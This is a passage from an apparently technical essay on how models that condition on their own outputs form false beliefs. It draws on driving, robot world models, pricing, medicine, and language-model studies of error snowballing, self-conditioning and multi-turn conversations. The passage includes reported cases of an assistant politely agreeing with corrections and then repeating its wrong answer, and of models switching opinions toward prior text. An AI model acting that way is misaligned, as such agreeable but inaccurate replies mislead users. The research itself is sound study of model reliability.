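With more data, more sensors and a larger network, the final model scored 62 on the long routes and 95 on the short ones. It completed 87% of the short routes without an infraction, while its expert completed 97%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the general limits of cloning, such as compounding errors and an inability to recover after leaving the route. The gap was far larger in a town excluded from training, where the model scored only 4 on a distance-adjusted version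 of the measure and the original expert scored 58.5. Including that town in the training data raised the model's score to about 15, so unfamiliar streets were only part of the difficulty.

These fixes worked because the researchers could rewrite the expert's program. Nobody can do the same with human drivers, who may hear a siren, exchange a glance with a pedestrian or remember a dangerous junction. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to human demonstrations. When a recording omits what the driver noticed, it is probably more practical to add sensors to the learner or have an expert label the learner's own journeys.

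### World models that expect success

A world model predicts what will happen after a given series of actions, often as video. A robot can use one to compare plans before moving, which works only if the model can recognize a bad plan. Developers often train these models on demonstrations, most of which succeed.

In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. The video model Wan2.2 instead generated a clean, successful lift, even though its instructions specified a failed attempt. The paper calls this optimism bias and attributes it to training on mostly successful attempts.

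*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examined the bias more systematically. The researchers adapted a model to a new scene using only successful demonstrations, then gave it 71 action sequences that had failed in a task with a cup. An automatic measure classed 65 of the model's predictions as resembling success, but this measure overcounted successes. In a separate set of 15 failing actions, it counted 13 predicted successes, while a majority of human judges saw only 8.

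The researchers then fixed the model with training that included most of the 71 failures. The judges now saw no successes among the 15 predictions, while the automatic measure counted 6. The model's scores for successful actions hardly changed. Extra training on successful demonstrations didn't bring the same improvement, so including the failures probably caused it.

Part of the cause may be confounding from keeping only successes. Suppose a loose grip holds a dry cup but drops a wet one, and the two cups look the same on camera. If a developer discards the failures, loose grips appear only with dry cups, and the model learns that a loose grip always works.

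A simpler explanation for some of the errors is that the failing actions may have been unlike anything in the successful demonstrations, so the model predicted the usual outcome. Training on failures would correct both problems, and neither study separates them. Either way, a robot that chooses plans by their predicted results can rate a bad plan as highly as a sound one.

### Prices and prescriptions

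Records of business decisions are often much worse than recordings of robots, because nobody made them to show a machine what the decision maker saw. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a model may wrongly learn that higher prices increase sales.

Suppose an airline sells 150 tickets at $400 in a holiday week and 100 tickets at $200 in an ordinary week. A model given only prices and sales will predict 150 sales whenever the price is $400. If the airline charges $400 in an ordinary week, it may sell 40. Adding the date to the records would solve this problem, but the airline's staff may also have set prices based on things the records don't show, such as a concert or a rival's cancelled flights.

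Poor sales will soon show that the forecast was wrong, but demand may have changed by the time the model has learned from them. Shao suggests using fuel costs as an instrument instead. They change ticket prices without directly affecting how many people want to fly, so the resulting changes in sales show the effect of price. Shao cautions that real data may not meet the assumptions behind such methods.

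Medical treatment can fail all three conditions. A doctor may choose a drug because the patient is frail, and frailty also affects recovery but may go unrecorded. The outcome may take months to appear, and the treatment may be impossible to undo. Shao lists medicine, lending and driving among the fields where learning by trial and error can be costly, dangerous or infeasible. The same problems make it hard to correct a model by retraining it on the results of its own actions.

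### Verdicts by domain

Most experiments in these domains measure how well an agent does its task, which also depends on how much data it had and how well it learned. The last column separates measured results from conclusions supported only by argument.

| Domain | What the expert knew that the model doesn't | When observations reveal it | Is conditioning safe? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with engine labels | Nothing that affects the labels | Not needed | Yes | Argument from the rules; strong play measured |
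| Cards, expert sees only its own hand | Nothing, if the model sees that hand too | Not needed | Yes | Argument |
| Cards, expert sees every hand | Opponents' cards | At the end or never | No | Argument |
| Simulated robots, full state | Nothing | Not needed | Yes | Argument; cloning's success measured |
| Simulated robots, velocities hidden | Speed of each joint | After about two frames | Nearly, but copying can still ruin performance | Safety argued; copying measured |
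| Robots handling objects | Sometimes whether a grasp worked | Usually soon, if cameras show it | Often | Argument; benefits of memory measured |
| Driving with an all-seeing expert | Hidden road users, exact speeds, full route | Often too late | No | Harm from hidden knowledge measured; self-delusion argued |
| World models trained on successes | Conditions that made an action work | Only after the action fails | No | False forecasts measured; cause uncertain |
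| Pricing and medical treatment | Demand, or a patient's condition | Late or never | No | Argument |

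## Do language models meet the conditions?

Ordinary text is more like records of prices and prescriptions than records of chess games, because writers leave out most of what they know. A biographer looks up where someone was born and writes only the name of the town. A support agent reads a customer's account before replying, but the transcript contains only the reply. What these writers knew influenced both their words and what came next, so it is a latent confounder for a model that learns from the text alone.

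Suppose a model is writing a biography of a real but obscure chemist, and as far as it can tell, four towns are equally likely to be her birthplace. It samples one of them, Lyon. In the biographies it was trained on, the stated birthplace was right 98% of the time. After writing "born in Lyon", the model therefore gives Lyon a probability of 0.98, although the true probability is still 0.25, and picks a school and a first employer to match.

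In fiction this would be useful, because a life story is better when details such as the chemist's birthplace stay consistent. But what the model writes doesn't change where she was really born. The false belief does harm once a reader relies on the biography, or once something outside the model, such as a user or a search engine, responds to it.

### The fast-food assistant

Ortega and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks an AI what is on the menu. The AI says cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, and the AI agrees, but when asked again it says cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it a second time, and it politely agrees, then gives the same wrong answer when asked a third time.

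Their four-word sentence, in which the model writes only the second word, $x_2$, shows what went wrong. With θ for whatever the people in the training data knew, the correct belief after three words is

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \times P(x_1 \mid \theta) \times P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2).$$

A model that conditions on everything multiplies the right-hand side by one more factor, $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$, which is the probability that a person who knew $\theta$ would have written what the model wrote.

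The same formula works for whole remarks. Let θ be the item on the menu, $x_1$ the question, $x_2$ the AI's "cheeseburgers" and $x_3$ the correction. Suppose the two items are equally likely beforehand, and the restaurant staff in the training data named the right one 99% of the time. A customer who hears "cheeseburgers" objects 90% of the time if the menu has tacos and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The correct odds after the objection are 9 to 1 for tacos. But the conditioning model also treats its own answer as if a member of staff had given it, which multiplies the odds by 99 in favor of cheeseburgers. It ends up at 11 to 1 for cheeseburgers.

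Between the two wrong answers, the AI agreed that tacos were on the menu. This is harder to explain, because a conditioning model should take its own "tacos are on the menu" as strong evidence for tacos. The conversation makes sense if staff often agreed with customers out of politeness, so that their agreement was only weak evidence of what was on the menu.

The model's words still appear in the correct formula, in the factor for $x_3$, because the customer's "no" can't be interpreted without the remark it answers. To intervene, the model should therefore keep its earlier replies but treat them as remarks from someone with no knowledge of the menu.

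As with the slot machines, feedback has to be more accurate than the expert was. Customers would have to be right more than 99% of the time before one correction outweighed one answer. Putting the menu in the model's input would be easier and would remove the confounder.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, with explanations that included at least one false claim. ChatGPT could separately identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%, so ignorance doesn't explain most of them. Self-delusion might, but the models might also just be following a pattern in their training text. Explanations usually support the answer before them, and a model can learn to write them that way whether or not the answer is true.

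*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long answers. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the version with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Despite the paper's title, the larger model made far fewer unsupported claims. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the small model and 29% of the time in the large one. Multiplying by these ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the large model was still more reliable in that case.

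Unsupported claims might cluster because a model knows some parts of a subject less well than others. The pattern persisted when Chakrabarti looked only at answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but even those answers can contain a stretch that the model finds difficult. A further experiment intervened between an unsupported claim and the next claim, comparing the model's probabilities with those of a stronger model and making words less likely where the two disagreed unusually strongly. This prevented between 21% and 60% of the second unsupported claims. However, the stronger model may have contributed knowledge as well as stopping one unsupported claim from leading to another.

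Another of Chakrabarti's results fits self-delusion more closely. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers several times, and developers use it to flag likely hallucinations. In a run of unsupported claims, semantic entropy was about 30% lower for the later claims than for the first. The model was more consistent about the later claims, as one would expect if it had treated the first as true. A developer who watches for signs of uncertainty is therefore more likely to catch the first unsupported claim than the ones that depend on it.

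Earlier errors don't always have this much influence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed one step in a correct chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) and made the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 28% of cases. The model openly corrected it in 27% and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the remaining 45%. In problems like these, the model can work out the truth from the question, which is still in the history, whereas the history in the chemist example doesn't include where the chemist was born.

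Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into an assistant, can in principle add to the confounding. Suppose people who know the correct answers write sample answers to four-option quiz questions. If the model has no idea which option is right, those people are in the same position as the expert in the prize-or-frog problem. The model learns to name one option firmly and then write as though it were true. Sample answers would be compliant data if they depended only on what the model could know, including "I don't know" where it has no basis for an answer. Writing such answers requires finding out what the model knows, which is much harder than writing correct answers.

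### An addition task with nothing hidden

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that needs no outside knowledge. The model's input includes a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 12 and the next word is worth −30, the answer is −18.

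All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate of about one mistake in every 22 turns would be enough to produce that result, but models did worse on later turns than on earlier ones. The scoring doesn't cause this decline, since a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

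The researchers suspected that the models' own mistakes were part of the cause, so they rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the input. Accuracy fell further as they added errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

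Larger models handled the length much better. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still fell as the proportion of errors in that history rose, so increasing model size hadn't eliminated self-conditioning.

Qwen3's thinking models, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may have been approaching each turn afresh, because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

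Other models prompted to reason step by step still got worse as errors accumulated. Prompting Gemma 3 models to recheck the previous total helped at first, but the checks soon filled the context window. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This remedy suits the task because the last total contains everything needed for the next step.

### What could the hidden cause be?

The dictionary and all the words are in the history, so a hidden task can't explain self-conditioning, but the unknown reliability of whoever wrote the answers might. Suppose 95% of the people who write such records make mistakes 1% of the time, and the other 5% make them 30% of the time. Before seeing any answers, a model should expect an error about 2.5% of the time. A single error makes it 61% likely that the writer is careless and raises the expected error rate to 19%. A second error raises the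 rate to about 29%. A model that infers an error-prone writer will then make more errors itself, just as a chess model that infers a weak player from one blunder goes on to play badly.

The model may instead be continuing a pattern, since models readily pick up patterns from examples in their input and a list of wrong totals is a list of examples. Sinha and colleagues make this comparison. This may not be a separate explanation, because working out an author's habits and continuing a pattern can be two descriptions of the same calculation. Covariate shift is a more clearly distinct explanation. Long runs of incorrect sums are presumably rare in training data, and a model may do badly on them because they are unfamiliar.

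If models do worse after errors because they infer that the assistant is careless, the assistant's errors should do more harm than the user's, because a user's mistake is weak evidence of the assistant's reliability. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with wrong solutions placed either in the assistant's earlier turns or in a suggestion from the user. In spatial reasoning problems, accuracy fell by an average of 37% with the assistant's errors and 39% with the user's. In programming problems, it fell by 36% and 45%. An inference about a careless assistant can't explain the harm from the user's errors, so that harm at least must have another cause.

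Authorship did matter for opinions. Nam and colleagues asked the models about controversial claims, then showed them the opposite of their usual view. The models switched sides in 28% of responses when the opposing view appeared as their own earlier answer, compared with 18% when it came from the user.

Smaller models in the same study usually repeated the error they had seen. After ten turns with the same wrong answer to a difficult four-option science question, that answer made up at least 75% of each model's errors. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33%. In the running-sum task, the right answer changes every turn and there is no single wrong answer to repeat. The two experiments probably measure different effects, even though both show errors leading to more errors.

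*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) removed the influence of the facts by placing a yes or no in the model's earlier turn and then asking a different question. The effect on the second answer varied greatly between models. Moving the model's internal state a fixed step along one direction pushed the second answer the opposite way for at most 21% of questions in three base models, but for 96% in one instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Later training seems able to change how a model responds to what it has already said.

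### When reasoning doesn't help

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that reasoning often doesn't protect a model from errors in its history, though the results from Qwen3's thinking models might suggest that it does. They gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with an incorrect solution, and told them to check it before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems from two mathematics competitions, with and without one incorrect solution.

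| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, but the two sets had only 13 and 21 problems, so small differences are weak evidence. GPT-OSS-20B lost more than half its accuracy. Its results gradually got worse as it repeatedly revised its own solution, while results from a majority vote over independent attempts improved.

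Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy on most of the tests. In a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, their new attempts were also structurally closer to the wrong draft than attempts made without a draft. A model that has accepted the label "wrong" should have no false belief about the draft's answer, so this looks more like copying than self-delusion. The drafts came from a fixed group of models, and the model under test often hadn't written the draft it was given.

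Cheng and colleagues' result may differ from Sinha and colleagues' because of what the models had to read. In Sinha and colleagues' task, a thinking model could do the additions without considering its earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues required their models to examine the draft. Reasoning probably helps most when it lets a model go back to the original evidence.

### Conversations that go wrong early

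People seldom state everything they want in their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into fragments. In one example, a simulated user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The model learns only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers the first message with a number has to invent these figures.

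They ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models, on tasks that included programming, database queries and arithmetic. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the fragments in a single message kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

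Part of Laban and colleagues' explanation closely resembles self-delusion. Models tended to propose complete solutions too soon, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those solutions. Long replies contained more assumptions, which could lead a model to confuse the user's requirements with its own statements. In these conversations, as on the icy road, the informative observations come after the model has committed to a solution.

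In a follow-up test, the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating every fragment in one message, which raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59 to 77. The model scored 91 when it received the same fragments in a single message with no earlier conversation. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation must account for much of the remaining difference.

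*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the problem lies in a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and reports that a method for closing that gap greatly reduces the loss. Both explanations can be true, since a model that misreads an incomplete request is likely to guess, and its guess then becomes part of the history.

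Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting up the instructions lowered the score by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.19 for the older GPT-4o. They then replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged". Across five models and six tasks, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

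That gain is only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions, and it averages over large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calls to other software and fell by 0.13 on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.15 overall. Among tasks with a right or wrong result, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. When 60 of the most influential edits to single replies were repeated, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

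Blanking the replies is also cruder than intervening. It removes the model's guesses, but it also removes useful work, such as half-finished code, and the context for the user's later messages. The correct formula for the fast-food conversation keeps the context for the customer's "no". Blanking could therefore produce a small average gain whether the amount of self-delusion is small or fairly large.

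### A model's own words as memory

A model has a good reason to rely on things it wrote earlier. A number it worked out from its input is evidence about that input, unlike a box it picked at random. If a model's totals are right 99% of the time, it can reasonably assign a probability of 0.99 to its last total being right.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows both the value and the weakness of this kind of memory. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed 400 records one at a time. It began each answer with the number of records so far, which it could get by adding one to the number in its previous answer. The count was never wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps.

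Serval then changed one earlier answer so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it, although every record was still in the history and it could in principle have recounted them. When a reminder of the exact count came before each new message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

A second experiment put a block of irrelevant text before every message. Over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When every step also included a reminder, the count went wrong in no runs. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. It had some lasting effect in 8 of 15 runs, but the count later went wrong again in 4 of those 8.

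The experiment tested one small model on a very simple count, and the task required the model to carry a number forward. The results can't show whether the model held a false belief or was just adding one to the previous number. But the practical problem would be the same either way, because a correct count and a corrupted one look exactly the same in the history, and only an outside observation can distinguish them. Serval's reminders came from a program that already had the right answer, which an ordinary agent would have to find elsewhere.

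### What tools change

Many current agents can get evidence from outside the model, and this evidence often bears directly on what the model has just assumed. A coding agent can run the program it has written, and a research assistant can open the page it is about to cite.

Suppose a coding agent learned from engineers who usually knew the cause of a bug, so their fixes worked 90% of the time. The agent is guessing between two causes, so its fix has a 50% chance of working. After writing the fix, however, it wrongly treats its own action as evidence and raises the probability to 0.9. Tests fail for 5% of good fixes and 90% of bad ones, so a failure shifts the odds against the fix by a factor of 18. This outweighs the factor of 9 in the fix's favor that came from the agent's mistake. The agent now gives the fix a probability of 0.33, when the correct figure is 0.05. A second, independent failure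 lowers the agent's estimate to 0.03. An error showing that a function doesn't exist would immediately reveal that the fix doesn't work.

Frequent feedback also helps. An agent that runs a test after each change gets about one observation per action, while a model that writes a long report may make dozens of claims before getting any outside feedback. User corrections are also informative, but they come less often, and a user may not notice the mistake.

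Reinforcement learning helps a model meet the conditions because it trains the model on histories that contain its own actions, with rewards that depend on what really happened. An agent that treats a guess as fact tends to lose reward when the guess is wrong. Chat formats also mark which turns belong to the assistant. Informed people write those turns in demonstrations, but the model writes them in reinforcement learning, so it can learn to interpret them differently.

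A model can learn this only from histories like the ones it will later face. Nam and colleagues trained small models with ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, then tested them after three earlier turns with mistakes. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average score on three tests of social reasoning rose only from 43% to 46%. When the training also included histories with artificial mistakes, the score rose to 63%. On three tests of logical reasoning, the same change raised the score only from 40% to 43%. They also found that the better-trained models didn't necessarily improve when they made several real attempts in a row, since ignoring a wrong answer is a different skill from finding the right one.

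Long agent tasks produce histories that include the agent's own mistakes, so training on them should help more than training on single questions. This argument is based on how the training works. The thinking models resisted errors in the running sum, which is consistent with the argument, but they differed from the other models in more ways than their training.

### Evidence that agents don't collect

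Informative observations protect an agent only if it makes them. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It checks the amount and reads the guest list on the invitation, and both support its plan. But one guest cancelled by message, and the agent never looks at the messages.

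The BlackSwan method makes an agent pause before any action that changes something. The agent first states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways it could be wrong. It can look things up to test these suspicions but can't change anything. If the evidence confirms a suspicion, the agent has to draft a different action.

The researchers tested this with the model Qwen3.5-27B on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as payments and messages. On the harder tasks, the ordinary agent succeeded 58% of the time with thinking on and 48% with thinking off. BlackSwan raised this to 85% and 82%. ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence in favour of an action, reached 64% and 55% in the same tests.

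The agent could therefore often have looked up the decisive facts, but it acted without them. More reasoning without checking helped much less than checking. The results don't show why the ordinary agent failed to check. Self-delusion could explain it, because an agent that is already sure who came to dinner has no reason to check. The agent may equally have learned from demonstrations by people who didn't need to check, or have overlooked the possibility that a guest had cancelled.

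Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in published records of agents' failures. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, where agents carry out household tasks described in text. They caution that these figures are rough estimates, because whether a step in these tasks was correct is often a matter of judgement.

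In one of the ALFWorld failures, the agent didn't record in its notes which objects it had visited or what it had found there, and it repeated the omission in later notes. Notes like these are a weak point even for an agent with good tools, because the agent's summary of an observation, such as a test result, is its own statement. If the software discards the original result to save space, the agent can't check the summary against it.

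## How can one test whether conditioning is harmless?

*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes a door with two buttons and a coloured light. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. In recordings of the door, a person who can see the light presses A 90% of the time when it is red and 40% of the time when it is green. The recordings show the buttons and the door but not the light.

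In these recordings, the door opens after 77% of the presses of A and 80% of the presses of B, so B looks slightly better. But someone who can't see the light would open the door 60% of the time by pressing A and only 40% of the time by pressing B. A developer can't detect this from the recordings alone, but several tests can reveal it using other information.

### Forcing some of the actions

In the most direct test, the expert acts as usual up to some point, a program picks the next action at random, and the developer compares the model's forecast with what happens. The developer also checks the forecasts that follow the expert's own actions. If those are accurate and the forecasts after random actions aren't, the recordings are probably confounded.

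The program should draw each action with the probability that the expert would take it given the visible history. Each combination of history and action is then as common as in the recordings, so an error in the next forecast can't come from an unfamiliar situation. A well-trained model's own samples also work, because they don't depend on the light either. After several such actions, though, the histories may stop resembling the recordings, and covariate shift may cause some of the error.

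In the door example, ten random presses of B would usually be enough to detect the error, since the model predicts that about eight will work and only about four will. The gap for A is smaller, so about 50 presses are needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, turn the comparison into a statistical test for medical data. They estimate a treatment's effect from a randomised trial and again from ordinary records, then resample both data sets many times to see how much the difference between the estimates could vary by chance. In the door example, B looks better by 3 percentage points in the recordings, but A would look better by 20 with random presses. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because the trial may have been too small, or errors for different kinds of patient may have cancelled out in the average.

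*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) shows in simulation how random actions can help identify which of a robot's sensor readings its actions affect. The experiment added 12 irrelevant readings and a hidden process that could disturb the robot's actions, drive the irrelevant readings, or both. One method picked the readings most strongly associated with the actions, while the other compared ordinary runs with runs of random actions. The F1 scores below equal 1 when a method picked exactly the right readings.

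| The hidden process influences | Association with actions | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.919 | 0.934 |
| Only the actions | 0.724 | 0.934 |
| Only the irrelevant readings | 0.919 | 0.949 |
| Both | 0.403 | 0.949 |

When the hidden process influenced both, the association method wrongly accepted 8.5 of the 12 irrelevant readings on average. (Its score also fell when the process disturbed only the actions, so confounding doesn't account for the whole drop.)

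The random-action method used about 32,000 steps, which are easy to run in a simulator. On a real robot, random movements can be dangerous, and no hospital would assign ventilators at random. Choosing randomly among only the actions that the expert might well have taken reduces the risk but leaves the other actions untested.

Developers can apply the same idea to world models. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes showing a model a recorded sequence and asking what would have followed a different action. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) calls the difference between the two kinds of forecast an interventional prediction gap and warns that the error can spread between an agent's modules.

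### Leaving out the agent's own actions

An easier comparison needs no forced actions. The developer trains one model on the full history and another on the observations alone, then lets both act. If the model trained on the full history predicts the expert's choices better but performs worse, it is probably misusing the past actions.

That result doesn't identify the cause, because copying produces the same pattern. Across the six simulated tasks that Wen and colleagues used, imitators tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward the more their actions depended on their previous actions, compared with the expert's.

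The comparison can also miss self-delusion completely because, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* points out, imitators commonly recover past actions from the observations. Observations are also sometimes meaningless without the actions. In the five-armed bandit, a list of payouts doesn't show which arm is best unless it also shows which arm produced each payout. A model without the actions would therefore be right one time in five, no better than a deluded agent that has settled on a random arm.

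Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested four chat models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations. They compared replies written with the full conversation to replies written with shortened versions of it, and had GPT-5 judge the results. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full reply, or better. Replacing the earlier replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly.

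In one conversation, the user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from its earlier reply that caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when it couldn't see that reply.

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, most of the earlier replies came from whichever chatbot the user had originally talked to, so it doesn't test how a model treats its own words. They also ran a version in which each model's own replies went back into the conversation. In that version, leaving the replies out often worked about as well as keeping them.

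*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model is, on average, less likely to be right when it sees its earlier replies than when it sees only the user's messages. This seems to fit maths problems given in pieces, where early replies contain guesses, better than the ordinary conversations that Huang and colleagues collected.

### Looking for what the expert knew

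If the developer can obtain some of the information that the model lacks, there is a test that needs no new actions at all. The developer trains one model to predict the expert's actions from the history and another from the history plus the candidate information *U*. In compliant data, *U* can't help. Otherwise, for perfectly trained models, the log loss falls on average by

$$H(A \mid h) - H(A \mid h, U) = I(U; A \mid h).$$

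This is the same mutual information that measures the average false update about *U* when a model conditions on an action it sampled, so the test estimates the size of the problem as well as detecting it. In the door example, seeing the light improves predictions of the button by about 0.21 bits.

An improvement shows that the data aren't compliant, provided that the first model had already extracted everything it could from the history. Conditioning may still be harmless, since *U* might be a matter of taste, such as British spelling, so the developer also has to check whether *U* helps to predict what follows the action. *U* must be recorded before the action, because a note written afterwards may mention what the expert did.

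It can be hard to think of the right candidates. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) starts with three databases of intensive-care records in which mechanical ventilation appears to increase deaths among the patients who received it, even after adjusting for age, sex and recorded signs of illness. Doctors would not accept that result. They presumably ventilated the patients who looked worse in ways that the databases don't capture.

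They suggest showing a doctor two patients with similar records and asking why only one received a ventilator. For a first trial on real records, they used clinical notes in place of a doctor. A language model predicted ventilation from the records and the notes, and they deleted one medical concept at a time to see whether the predicted probability fell by more than a percentage point. They judged that 17 of the 20 concepts that most often caused such a drop in 2,000 pairs of patients were clinically plausible reasons for ventilation, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

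Adjusting for these concepts made no significant difference to the estimated effect on deaths. Plečko and colleagues suspect that the notes are too incomplete, since even important conditions appear in only a minority of patients' notes. Finding some real confounders therefore doesn't show that one has found enough of them. Experts also can't report influences they are unaware of, like the gust of wind that moves both a pilot's hand and the drone.

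### Testing for posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer is a posterior sampler, which wouldn't mistake its own pulls for an expert's. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues investigated whether real networks are posterior samplers too, by testing for two properties that every posterior sampler must have under their assumptions.

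One test is sufficient-statistic invariance. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity. In an ordinary bandit, the number of pulls and the total payout of each arm form a sufficient statistic, so a posterior sampler should choose each arm with the same probability in any two histories with the same pull counts and total payouts. Chen and colleagues checked whether the model's choices changed when they rearranged histories so that the payouts rose from lowest to highest, or replaced each arm's payouts with others that had the same average.

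The other is the martingale property, which requires a forecast to equal the average of the forecasts the model would make after imagining more data. For the coins that land on 1 either 20% or 80% of the time, the forecast for another 1 is 0.68 after one toss of 1. If the next imagined toss is a 1, the forecast rises to about 0.765, and if it is a 0, the forecast falls to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, which equals the forecast before the imagined toss.

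Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had already found that language models of the time, including GPT-4, violated this property, particularly when generating long sequences. They call these violations "introspective hallucinations" because a model's forecast changes on average although it has received no new information.

Chen and colleagues used five-armed bandits with either continuous or yes-or-no payouts, and ten-armed bandits in which two hidden numbers determined every arm's average payout. Because the original Decision-Pretrained Transformer predicts only actions and can't simulate payouts, they also trained two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its payout, and GDPT predicts the next pull and payout in recordings of Thompson sampling.

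All three models failed every test of invariance. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two. Many p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁰. A network designed to ignore the order of the history passed the sorting test but failed the others.

Even small violations could have produced those p-values, because each test used 5,000 samples. If the change in an arm's probability varied between samples with a standard deviation of 0.05, an average change of 0.02 would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. In the bandits with continuous payouts, GDPT earned nearly as much as Thompson sampling, although its action probabilities remained measurably different.

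The tests themselves may also have caused some of the failures. Sorted payouts don't resemble anything in the training data, and the replacement payouts varied about twice as much as real ones, so the models were partly being tested on unfamiliar histories. DPT′ also simulates the payout of the best arm whichever arm it has sampled, which can make even a perfectly trained model fail the martingale test. Suppose there are three arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If a perfectly trained DPT′ gives the arms probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of being the best, one simulated pull raises the first probability to 0.616 on average. GDPT's failures are better evidence about imperfect training.

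### Why a deluded model can pass

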